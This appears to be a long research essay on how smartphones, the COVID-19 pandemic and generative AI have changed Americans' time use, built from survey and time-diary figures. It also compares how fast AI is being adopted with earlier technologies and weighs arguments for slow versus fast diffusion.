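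Research on phone bans in schools mostly measures learning, but Goodyear and colleagues (2025) studied mental well-being. They compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools and found that well-being was no better where phone rules were strict. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during school hours, but not detectably less over the whole week. Figlio and Özek (2025) studied a ban in a large Florida school district, where suspensions jumped at first and test scores rose by about one percentile point in the second year. In a randomized trial with nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges, Sungu and colleagues (2025) found that collecting phones before class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations.

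The dispute persists partly because the two sides are answering different questions. Twenge (2019) accepts that in some studies heavier users of social media also see more of their friends, but objects that these studies compare teenagers who all live among smartphone users. If everyone's friends have stopped going out, a girl who deletes her accounts misses the messages without getting the old social life back. A trial that takes one person at a time off social media cannot measure this kind of harm.

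This is a good argument that the trials may understate the damage, but it is not evidence of the damage, and a national trend has many possible causes. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 10, 2025, is closer to the right test because it applies to a whole age group at once.

On current evidence, social media probably makes the average user slightly unhappier. It may also seriously harm a minority of teenagers, but no study has shown that phones caused most of the rise in depression.

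### What people would accept to give it up

People are reluctant to give up social media, even if it makes them a little unhappier. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans whether they would give up a service for a certain payment. The researchers enforced some of the Facebook choices to give people a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $48 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In the 2020 trial by Allcott and colleagues, the median price for four weeks was about $100.

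The answers for whole categories of service were hypothetical and much higher. The median person wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,414 for e-mail, $3,648 for digital maps and $322 for social media. The amounts for all eight categories in the study total about $32,000 a year, more than many of the respondents could have earned. The larger sums show that people can't picture managing without search, but they are not believable as a measure of income.

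The price people ask to leave a platform alone also includes compensation for being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) showed this among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave together. For Instagram, the two figures were $47 and $10. A high asking price therefore does not prove that users are better off because the product exists, and the students' choices give some support to Twenge's point about group effects.

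These valuations matter for AI because measured productivity grew slowly during the smartphone decade. Output per hour in the United States rose by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, less than half the 2.8 percent of the preceding decade. One explanation is that free apps improved life without appearing in the statistics. Chad Syverson tested this explanation in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) and calculated that annual output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher without the slowdown.

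At $48 a month for each of 250 million adults, Facebook would be worth about $145 billion a year, or one twentieth of the gap. The estimated value of search is large enough to close the gap, but Americans already had search engines and e-mail before the slowdown began, so only the improvement since then should count. The smartphone seems to have been very useful while adding little to growth, and AI could turn out the same way.

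### The base rate from the smartphone

Nearly everyone adopted the smartphone, and it changed what people did within each hour, and whom they met, far more than how they divided the day. Between 2007 and 2017, 27 minutes of the day shifted from some activities to others. The smartphone can account for perhaps 8 of those minutes, and only if it caused all of the increase in leisure.

Adding 8 minutes to the 32 that had shifted by 2025 would bring the total to 40, just inside the range for continuity. If AI follows the smartphone's pattern, whether the 2036 total crosses the 45-minute threshold will depend more on slow changes in work and sleep than on AI. To produce a large change by itself, AI would have to reduce the hours people spend at work, which the smartphone did not do.

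## What the COVID-19 pandemic changed for good

Household appliances and smartphones spread as people chose to buy them, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced almost everyone to change their day within weeks in the spring of 2020, mostly with devices they already owned. Americans spent an average of 339 minutes a day outside the home in February 2020 and 163 in May, according to ScienceBlog. No household invention ever changed daily life that fast. That speed matters less for a forecast than how much of the change people kept once they could go back.

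### The size of the shock

Interviewers for the American Time Use Survey stopped calling between mid-March and early May 2020, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared May 10 to December 31 with the same months of 2019. Although this leaves out the weeks with the strictest restrictions, leisure rose by 32 minutes a day and household activities by about 13, so at least 45 minutes of the average day shifted between activities in a single year. (The Bureau counted travel separately from the activity it was for, which probably raises the figure somewhat.) Only 32 minutes shifted between 2016 and 2025, a period that includes the pandemic, so by 2025 much of the 2020 change had reversed or other changes had cancelled it out.

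The table compares 2020 with the latest figures. The 2025 figures for time alone or with others come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by sex and household composition*, and those for travel, shopping and schoolwork come from its *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. E-commerce's shares of retail sales come from FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026).

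| Measure | 2019 | 2020 | Latest | Share of the 2020 change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed people working at home on days they worked | 22% | 42% | 35% (2025) | 65% |
| Travel, minutes a day | 73 | 47 | 59 (2025) | 54% |
| Waking hours alone | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.8 (2025) | 80% |
| Waking hours with people from outside the household | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 (2025) | 62% |
| Shopping, minutes a day | 22 | 17 | 18 (2025) | 80% |
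| Online share of retail sales | about 11% | about 16% | 17.1% (spring 2026) | all |
| Hours helping children with schooling, on days adults did so | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 (2025) | 18% |

The last column is a rough guide, partly because the 2025 diaries cover the whole year and the earlier ones do not. It also includes every change since 2019, and the pandemic clearly did not cause all the growth in online shopping. The online share of retail sales was already growing by nearly one percentage point a year before the pandemic, and at that pace it would have reached about 17 percent in 2026 anyway. The share grew by roughly five years' worth in one spring, then hardly moved for several years while the old trend caught up.

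The increase in time alone is more likely to be a lasting effect. Time alone is still 46 minutes a day above its 2019 level, and people have not spent the extra time at home with their families. Americans spent 4.5 waking hours a day with members of their household in 2019, 4.8 in 2020 and 4.3 in 2025. Coworkers and customers account for nearly half of the time people spend with anyone from outside the household, so remote work probably explains much of the drop in that time. Among teenagers aged 15 to 19, time alone rose from 4.3 hours a day to 6.0 in 2020, and about half of that increase had reversed by 2025.

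Schooling went back to normal fastest. By December 2021, 99 percent of American schools were open for in-person teaching, according to the American Planning Association's *How Cities Can Plan For Persistent Remote Work*.

### Work at home

Working at home grew very slowly before the pandemic. On days they worked, 19 percent of employed people did some or all of their work at home in 2003 and 22 percent in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By 2025 the figure was 35 percent. At the pace of 2003 to 2016, the rise from 22 to 35 percent would have taken more than fifty years.

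This measure counts even someone who answers e-mail at home for twenty minutes before leaving for the office as working at home. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis use a stricter one. In a monthly online survey since May 2020, they have asked Americans aged 20 to 64 where they worked on each full day (six hours or more) of the previous week. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of paid days worked from home at about 26 percent in July 2026. The share peaked at 61.6 percent in May 2020, according to Zacks.

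The table compares the two measures. The diary figures for 2019 and 2024 come from Fortune's *How Americans spend their time* (2025). The 2019 figure is higher than the 22 percent above because it covers the whole year.

| Year | Did some work at home on days worked | Full paid days at home, four-year degree | Full paid days at home, high school or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 19% | | |
| 2016 | 22% | | |
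| 2019 | 24% | | |
| 2020 (part) | 42% | 54.5% | 31.4% |
| 2021 | 38% | 40.0% | 23.9% |
| 2022 | 34% | 37.2% | 20.3% |
| 2023 | 35% | 34.8% | 20.1% |
| 2024 | 33% | 33.8% | 20.3% |
| 2025 | 35% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| 2026 (part) | | 30.8% | 19.1% |

The figures for less educated workers look too high. In the 2025 diaries, 19 percent of workers with a high school diploma and no college did any work at home on a given working day, so a similar group is unlikely to have spent 21 percent of its days entirely at home. A likely cause, which Barrero and colleagues acknowledge, is that an online survey may reach too many people who are comfortable with technology, especially among the least educated. The true national share of days at home is probably somewhat below 26 percent.

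The two sources are more consistent for graduates. In the diaries, the share of workers with a bachelor's degree who did some work at home rose from 37 percent in 2019 to 65 percent in 2020, and was 51 percent in 2025.

Few people have left the workplace completely. Over the year to August 2026, 62 percent of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26 percent split their week and 12 percent were fully remote. In the diaries, 70 percent of employed people still did at least some work at their workplace on days they worked in 2025, down from 83 percent in 2016.

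Return-to-office campaigns have had a modest effect. The share of men working at home fell from 34 percent in 2023 to 29 percent in 2024, while the share of women stayed flat. In Marketplace's *Latest time use survey shows Americans are spending more time at home*, Sarah Flood, a researcher at the University of Minnesota, suggested that technology and finance firms, which employ more men, were calling people back. The share of men working at home was 31 percent in 2025.

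Barrero and colleagues describe working from home as stabilizing since about 2023, which fits the data for workers without a degree. Among people with a four-year degree, the share of days worked at home has fallen by 4 points since then. If it kept falling by 4 points every three years, it would reach about 17 percent by 2036. That seems unlikely, since employers' plans for the coming year have matched actual practice since mid-2022, but the current level may not be permanent. Barrero and colleagues estimate that the pandemic increased working from home by as much as almost 40 years of growth at the earlier rate would have.

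### The longer move indoors

Working from home is only part of the increase in time spent at home. In *Homebound*, Sharkey (2024) used American time-use diaries and found that adults spent 99 more minutes a day at home in 2022 than in 2003. The increase began long before the pandemic and had reached a little over half an hour a day by 2019.

Half an hour over 16 years is about 2 minutes a year. At that rate, the increase would have reached a little under 40 minutes by 2022, so the pandemic accounts for roughly the other hour.

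*Going Nowhere Faster* (Morris, Speroni and Taylor, 2024) compared Americans' time-use diaries from 2019 with those from 2021 to 2023. Since 2019, time on activities outside the home had fallen by about 51 minutes a day and travel by 12, and most of the changes remained in 2023. The earlier trend would have cut travel by only 1 minute. The researchers' popular account, *America is becoming a nation of homebodies*, says the pandemic "merely accelerated" a trend that began in 2003. "Merely" understates the change, since an extra hour at home would have taken thirty years at the old pace.

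Sharkey also calculated how much of each activity people did at home. The table gives the rise since 2003, in percentage points.

| Activity | Rise by 2019 | Rise by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2 | 14 |
| Education | 12 | 12 |
| Eating and drinking | 3 | 9 |
| Socializing and leisure | 2 | 6 |
| Religious activities | 17 | 26 |

Education at home had been increasing for years, rose sharply during the school closures, and then returned to where it had been. Work at home barely changed before 2020 and then jumped. Religious activity at home showed a mix of the two patterns.

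About 71 percent of the increase in time at home comes from people doing things at home that they used to do elsewhere, including working, eating and worshipping. Counting only the minutes that moved from one activity to another misses nearly all of this change. The increase was largest among people aged 15 to 24, who spent 124 more minutes a day at home in 2022 than in 2003. Of those minutes, 57 were added before the pandemic.

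The survey may overstate the increase in time at home, because fewer than half of the people it approaches now take part, and those who stay home a lot may be easier to reach by telephone. Sharkey tested for this as far as the data allowed, and the increase was still 92 minutes without the survey's corrections for nonresponse. Sharkey also found that people reported being less happy during activities at home than during the same activities elsewhere, but those answers date from 2010 to 2013, before many people had arranged their lives around being at home.

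### Why some changes lasted

Barrero, Bloom and Davis predicted in their 2021 paper *Why Working from Home Will Stick* that about 20 percent of full workdays would take place at home after the pandemic, up from 5 percent before it. Their reasons included new investment, better experiences than expected and less stigma. The prediction turned out to be a little low.

Remote work spread quickly partly because the tools already existed. In 2019, more than a third of graduates were doing some work at home on their working days, so the laptops and broadband were largely in place. If every household had needed to buy a new machine first, the change would have spread gradually over years.

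Firms and workers also had to learn remote work only once. A company with remote staff has to set up secure access, put its files online and find managers who can judge work they do not watch. Before 2020, companies faced these costs without knowing whether they would benefit. By 2022 they had spent the money, and going back would not have recovered it. ConsumerAffairs' *Home alone Americans spending more time at home post pandemic* (2024) reports that Morris and colleagues also consider people learning to use existing technology in new ways a key driver.

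Office workers all switched to working from home at the same time in 2020, so their meetings moved online. In 2016, an employee who stayed home alone missed the meeting. The college students who wanted to leave TikTok only as a group faced the same kind of problem. The switch also removed most of the stigma, since bosses who have worked from home for a year can't easily call it shirking.

Remote schooling doesn't fit this explanation well. The tools existed, teachers and pupils learned to use them, and everybody switched together, yet it was nearly gone within two years. It lacked the support of the people who could end it. Video lessons don't look after children as schools do. In 2020, adults whose youngest child was between 6 and 12 spent 1.6 more hours a day than in 2019 with a child in their care while doing something else. Mothers also did more of the teaching. On days when they helped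 with schooling, women spent 2.4 hours on it and men spent 1.7.

To last, a forced change therefore also has to suit the people who can reverse it. Employers can reverse remote work, and the outcome is close to what they wanted. They plan for employees to work from home 1.3 to 1.5 days a week, and workers who have done so would like about half a day more than they get.

### What a shock could lock in for AI

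Using AI agents for office work meets these conditions best. The software exists, and much of the remaining cost is in reorganizing work around it, as it was when factories switched from steam to electricity. Firms would also gain more by switching together, since an agent that sends invoices is more useful when the customer's agent can pay them. Employees who worry about looking lazy for using AI would have less reason to worry once their boss required it. Unlike remote schooling, the change would suit the people who decide whether to keep it, in this case employers, provided the agents' work was good enough. A shock that forced thousands of firms to cut costs in the same year could plausibly bring forward a decade of gradual change.

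Such a shock would affect some workers more than others. Barrero and colleagues find that generative AI use is highest among people who split their week between home and office and lowest among those who work fully on site. The workers whose days changed most in 2020 would probably see the most change again, while cooks and bus drivers might notice little.

AI tutors used at home, unlike those used in school buildings, would have the same problem as video lessons, because parents would still need someone to look after the children. AI companions need no coordination, so a new lockdown could bring them many users at once. Whether those users stayed would depend on how much they went back to seeing people, and the figures on time spent alone suggest that some would not go back fully.

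Household robots are the opposite case. However strong the demand, a shock can't lock in the use of a machine that few people own.

### Adding shocks to a ten-year forecast

Even a shock that is unlikely in any one year deserves some weight over ten. If p is its yearly probability, the chance of getting through a year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through ten years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself ten times, so the chance of at least one shock is

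P = 1 − (1 − p)^10

If the yearly chance p is 2 percent, the chance over ten years is P = 1 − 0.98^10 = 1 − 0.817, or about 18 percent. Multiplying 2 percent by ten gives 20 percent, which is close, but this shortcut fails for larger numbers. For a yearly chance of 10 percent, it gives 100 percent over ten years, while the correct figure is 65 percent.

In *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (2021), Marco Marani and colleagues used a record they assembled of epidemics since 1600 to estimate that the chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 is about 2 percent a year. They estimated that one as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs once in 400 years, which is a 2.5 percent chance per decade. They warned that new diseases passing from animals to people could raise the yearly odds of extreme epidemics up to threefold. If the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as COVID-19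 tripled to 6 percent, the chance of another pandemic that severe by 2036 would be 46 percent.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that each year is independent of the others. Neither is quite true of pandemics or wars, but the error is small compared with the uncertainty about p. Even if each particular disaster is improbable, the chance of at least one can be close to even. With three independent dangers, each at 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45 percent.

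A shock matters for 2036 only if it leaves a lasting change or is still going on that year. If half of all pandemics on this scale permanently changed how people work, the 18 percent chance would fall to 9. The chance of a pandemic in 2036 is only 2 percent, but one would badly distort the result. Adding the 45 minutes that moved in 2020 to the 32 that had already moved by 2025 gives 77 minutes, a large change even without any effect from AI.

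### Shocks that could speed AI up or hold it back

A recession is by far the most likely of these events. The National Bureau of Economic Research counts twelve that began in the United States between 1948 and 2020, or about one every six years. If the chance of one starting in any given year is one in six, the chance of at least one starting in ten years is 84 percent, so a forecast for 2036 that leaves out a recession omits something that will probably happen.

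Recessions can hasten automation because firms that are already cutting staff have less to lose by reorganizing. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, published in 2018, Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared American metropolitan areas after the recession of 2007–2009. Employers in the worst-hit areas raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere did, and the requirements stayed high until at least 2015. The increases accompanied more investment in equipment, which suggests that firms were changing how they worked and not just taking advantage of plentiful applicants. But a recession would also cut funding for new data centers, so AI could spread through offices faster while improving more slowly.

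War has a similarly mixed effect. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that the US government's research contracts in the Second World War shaped where Americans invented things, and in which fields, for decades afterward. A government at war might fund AI just as heavily. But Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war there could stop the supply.

An AI disaster could hold the technology back even in countries it never touched. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed eight of its nuclear reactors within months and the last three in 2023. AI has no long record of comparable accidents, so any estimate of the probability of one is a guess. Giving up AI would probably also be harder than closing reactors, because a few dozen utilities run all the reactors, while hundreds of millions of people would have to stop using AI models, some of which run on their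 own computers.

Legal limits face the same difficulty. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians' use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose over the same period. AI's spread would probably slow more if several large countries at once restricted the companies that train and run the models than if one country only blocked its own users' access.

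## How fast AI is entering ordinary life

Office workers could start working from home within weeks in 2020 because most already had the equipment. AI chatbots also run on phones and computers that people bought for other reasons, so a company can release a new system to hundreds of millions of people in a day. But the system changes people's daily lives only after they try it, keep using it and come to rely on it, and fewer people reach each step.

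### What AI can do in December 2026

The best public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

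AI does less well at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When AI spreads slowly through offices, this may be partly because it can't yet do the whole job.

### From first use to reliance

Most working-age Americans now use generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or code on request. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use it for any purpose rose from 44.6 percent in the summer of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the spring of 2026. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, shows that the share of employed adults who use it for work fell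 from 33.3 percent in the summer of 2024 to 31 percent late that year, then rose to 45.2 percent by the spring of 2026.

The figure is lower among all adults, since that group includes retired people, who use chatbots much less. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42 percent, and 20 percent had asked for medical advice. More people, 60 percent, read the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results, which they can do without deciding to use AI.

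Regular use is about half as common. In Pew's survey, 24 percent of adults used a chatbot daily. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 34 percent among people aged 30 to 49 and 7 percent among those 65 and over. At work, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* found in August 2026 that 32 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a week and 16 percent used it daily. Daily use at work was 12 percent the previous fall, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

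Reliance on AI is harder to measure, and the best available number is the share of working time in which people use it. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of American work hours in the spring of 2026, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. Since 45 percent of workers use it, the average user uses it for about one working hour in seven. By workers' own rough estimates, it saved 2.2 percent of all work hours. That averages between 4 and 5 minutes a day per person aged 15 and over.

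In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 65 percent of employees in organizations that had introduced AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), also by Bick and colleagues, explains how AI can have so many users but so few hours of use. The researchers showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which they did and which they regularly did with AI. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks were regularly done with AI by more than half of the workers who did them. The highest share was 61.3 percent, for reading documents for technical information. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, colleagues use it for different parts of the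 job.

### Why estimates differ

Published figures for AI use at work range from about 6 percent to nearly 80 percent, and most are probably about right for what they measure. In a hypothetical town with ten firms and 100 workers, nine firms employ two people each and the tenth employs 82. Only the big firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it, each for one work hour in seven. This means 10 percent of firms use AI, 82 percent of workers are at a firm that uses it, 41 percent of workers use it themselves, and AI assists about 6 percent of work hours.

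TechInformed, summarizing a Federal Reserve staff note, puts AI adoption at about 18 percent of American firms at the end of 2025 and 41 percent of workers, with 78 percent of the labor force at firms that had adopted AI. According to the note, the figures differ partly because surveys word their questions differently, executives and staff know different things about their firm, and respondents may want to look modern.

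The figure for firms comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", so a firm whose staff used AI to draft e-mails could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then changed the wording to "any business function".

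Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, points out that among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12 percent answered yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30 percent to the new one by February 2026. Hardly any of that increase was real growth. The further rise to an average of 40.7 percent by October was real, because the question had stayed the same.

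*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32 percent, because larger firms were more likely to use AI.

Among all American businesses with employees, the share using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An executive order then made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so businesses seem to have understood the new term.

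That growth also shows that demand for AI held up after late 2025 and that any pause was short. At the time, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* took a fall in the Census figures, especially at the largest businesses, as a sign of weak demand.

Surveys of individuals also differ. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a quarter of generative AI users use it daily, although nearly 90 percent use it every week. In Pew's survey, about half of chatbot users used one daily. The lab also notes that one of three surveys of use at work shows a recent decline, while the other two show growth.

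Other rich countries are not far behind. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives. They found that 78 percent of American firms used AI, as did 71 percent of British, 65 percent of German and 59 percent of Australian firms, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent never used it.

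The Czech Statistical Office found that the share of firms using AI had doubled and that nearly three quarters of large firms used it (Podnikatel.cz, *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI*).

### AI and earlier technologies at the same age

The table measures time from each technology's first mass-market product, which is ChatGPT (November 2022) for generative AI and the iPhone (2007) for the smartphone. The early figures for AI, the internet and the personal computer come from The Harvard Crimson (2024), and the years to 40 percent come from the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The smartphone row uses the Nielsen and Pew figures from the smartphone section.

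| Technology | Early share of Americans using it | Years to reach about 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 39% after two years | 2 |
| Internet | 20% after two years | 5 |
| Smartphone | 28% of mobile subscribers after about three years | 5 |
| Personal computer | 20% after three years | 12 |

AI spread faster at the start than any earlier technology in the table. The comparison favors AI, though, because ChatGPT was free and worked on devices people already had, while a personal computer was a major purchase.

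The pace since then has been less remarkable. Assuming that everyone eventually uses generative AI, a curve fitted to Bick and colleagues' adoption figures for 2024 and 2026 implies that use takes about 11 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Television took under ten years and the smartphone took 13. Adoption in the first two years was much faster than this curve allows, probably because the keenest people could start for free. Adoption may level off well below 100 percent. Twenty years after their first mass-market products, the internet had reached 75 percent adoption and the personal computer 66 percent.

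Bick and colleagues found in late 2024 that generative AI's early spread through workplaces was about as fast as the personal computer's.

### Agents that shop and send e-mail

These figures mostly describe people typing questions to a chatbot. AI agents are at a much earlier stage. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send e-mail and make purchases without waiting for an instruction each time.

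Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is quick, but it is under 3 percent of the two countries' population, and opening an account does not mean that someone lets the agent do their shopping.

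Businesses have had agents for longer, and most still don't use them. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training program for small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 percent used AI and 15 percent had fully integrated it into core operations. Only 18 percent of the AI users had agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most to adopt new tools, so these figures may overstate adoption among small businesses generally.

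Employees delegate even less to AI. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which 6 percent of the small-business workers who used AI had it run workflows with minimal human involvement.

### Driverless taxis, city by city

Driverless taxi companies have to expand place by place, because each place needs cars, depots, permission and software that can handle the local streets. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but not to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles until 2024. Alphabet reported more than 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024. By November 2026 the figure was over half a million, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is about one ride a week for every 680 Americans.

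The cars' safety record looks good on average. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. But California barred the cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

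Waymo's city rides continued. By the end of November, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

A good average safety record was evidently not enough to keep freeways open to driverless cars. Regulators also respond to single mistakes, especially ones a human driver would be unlikely to make, and a fault in shared software can affect every car in the fleet.

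In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel what share of American rideshare trips would be driverless by the end of 2030. The share was 0.27 percent at the end of 2024. The median expert expected it to reach 20 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts) expected 8 percent. If the total number of trips stays the same, driverless rides have to double about every 12 months to reach 20 percent and every 15 months to reach 8 percent. Waymo's rides have doubled about every 14 months since October 2024. That is close to the pace needed for the superforecasters' estimate, but Waymo now has to maintain it without using freeways, which will make longer trips slower.

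Even if driverless cars made 20 percent of rideshare trips, most Americans would still drive themselves. Time diaries would show no change for the passengers, since a taxi ride counts the same with or without a driver.

### The case for slow spread

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will take decades to transform daily life. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They distinguish between improving AI models, building useful products with them, and people and organizations adapting to those products. Rapid progress in models does not make product development or adaptation equally fast.

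Safety concerns are one thing that slows the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. When errors can kill, people have good reason to test a system slowly where it will be used, and regulators often require this.

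Reorganization takes longer still. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Paul David, point to the slow electrification of factories. A law firm that only gives its staff a chatbot is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. To gain much more, the firm has to decide who checks the output, who is liable for mistakes and how to bill for work that now takes ten minutes.

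When Bick and colleagues first found that about 40 percent of adults used generative AI, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that their use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They added that comparisons with the personal computer ignored its price and how many hours people used it.

Later in 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article, set out where the two sides agree. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread slowly. Both sides accept that AI would behave like a normal technology for as long as it falls well short of human ability across the board. They also agree that a system with that ability would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it soon. So the argument for slow spread depends partly on AI remaining unable to do many things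 that people can.

### AI that installs itself

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the diffusion gap for office work, the time between AI being able to do the work and doing a large share of it. He measures it from when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to when it does half of them. He accepts that diffusion is hard, and notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them. He thinks there is an even chance that AI will close the gap in under ten years.

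His main reason is that much of the delay in adopting computers came from a shortage of people to install them. A company needed an IT department, security experts and special software, and might not want to pay for them. An AI able to do most office jobs could do this work too. It could start connecting itself to the company's systems the day after the contract was signed, and could also plan the staff training.

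Alexander considers regulation the strongest argument on the other side, and the source of almost all the risk that the gap lasts more than ten years. But he estimates that regulation delayed Waymo by only about five years, and many jobs need no government approval. He expects AI to build a record in those jobs that would help it win permission in others.

Waymo is weaker support for this than he suggests, because California restricted it despite its long record. The setback was only partial, though, since the state closed the freeways to Waymo but left the city streets open.

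### Testing both against the figures

Much of today's evidence fits the slow view. Equitable Growth reports that common measures of what AI can do predict that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 percent do. Privacy rules for sensitive records and the consequences of errors seem to hold use down. By contrast, 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted share. People with freedom over how they work often find unplanned uses for AI, but a secretary handling patient files may not have that freedom.

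People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and age, education and sex explain little of why some workers use it more than others doing similar work. This pattern is consistent with people learning by experience, which would deepen use gradually over years. But the earliest users may also have been the most enthusiastic to begin with.

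Alexander's argument is stronger against the obstacles that workers themselves report. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, 41 percent said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and 41 percent cited a lack of skills. A capable agent could plausibly solve both problems. GitHub's rewrite also suggests that replacing old software, long one of the most expensive parts of any reorganization, is getting much cheaper. But the most common obstacle, cited by 47 percent, was privacy or security, and an agent that needs access to a firm's accounts makes that worry worse.

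No survey yet shows AI installing itself on a large scale. Only 6 percent of small-business AI users let it work largely alone, so people are still doing most of the installing. This doesn't refute Alexander, because his timeline starts only when AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and Epoch AI's tests suggest it can't yet. Today's figures measure how fast people adopt AI as an assistant, and may be a poor guide to how fast firms would adopt AI that could replace workers.

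Firms expect their use of AI to grow steadily, and so far their six-month forecasts have been accurate. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9 percent of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and adoption matched that by the end of June. Around the turn of 2026, 22 percent expected to be using it within six months, and the actual share in July was just under that. Their longer-term forecasts may be too cautious. The Stanford lab reports that, on net, only 4 percent of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years.

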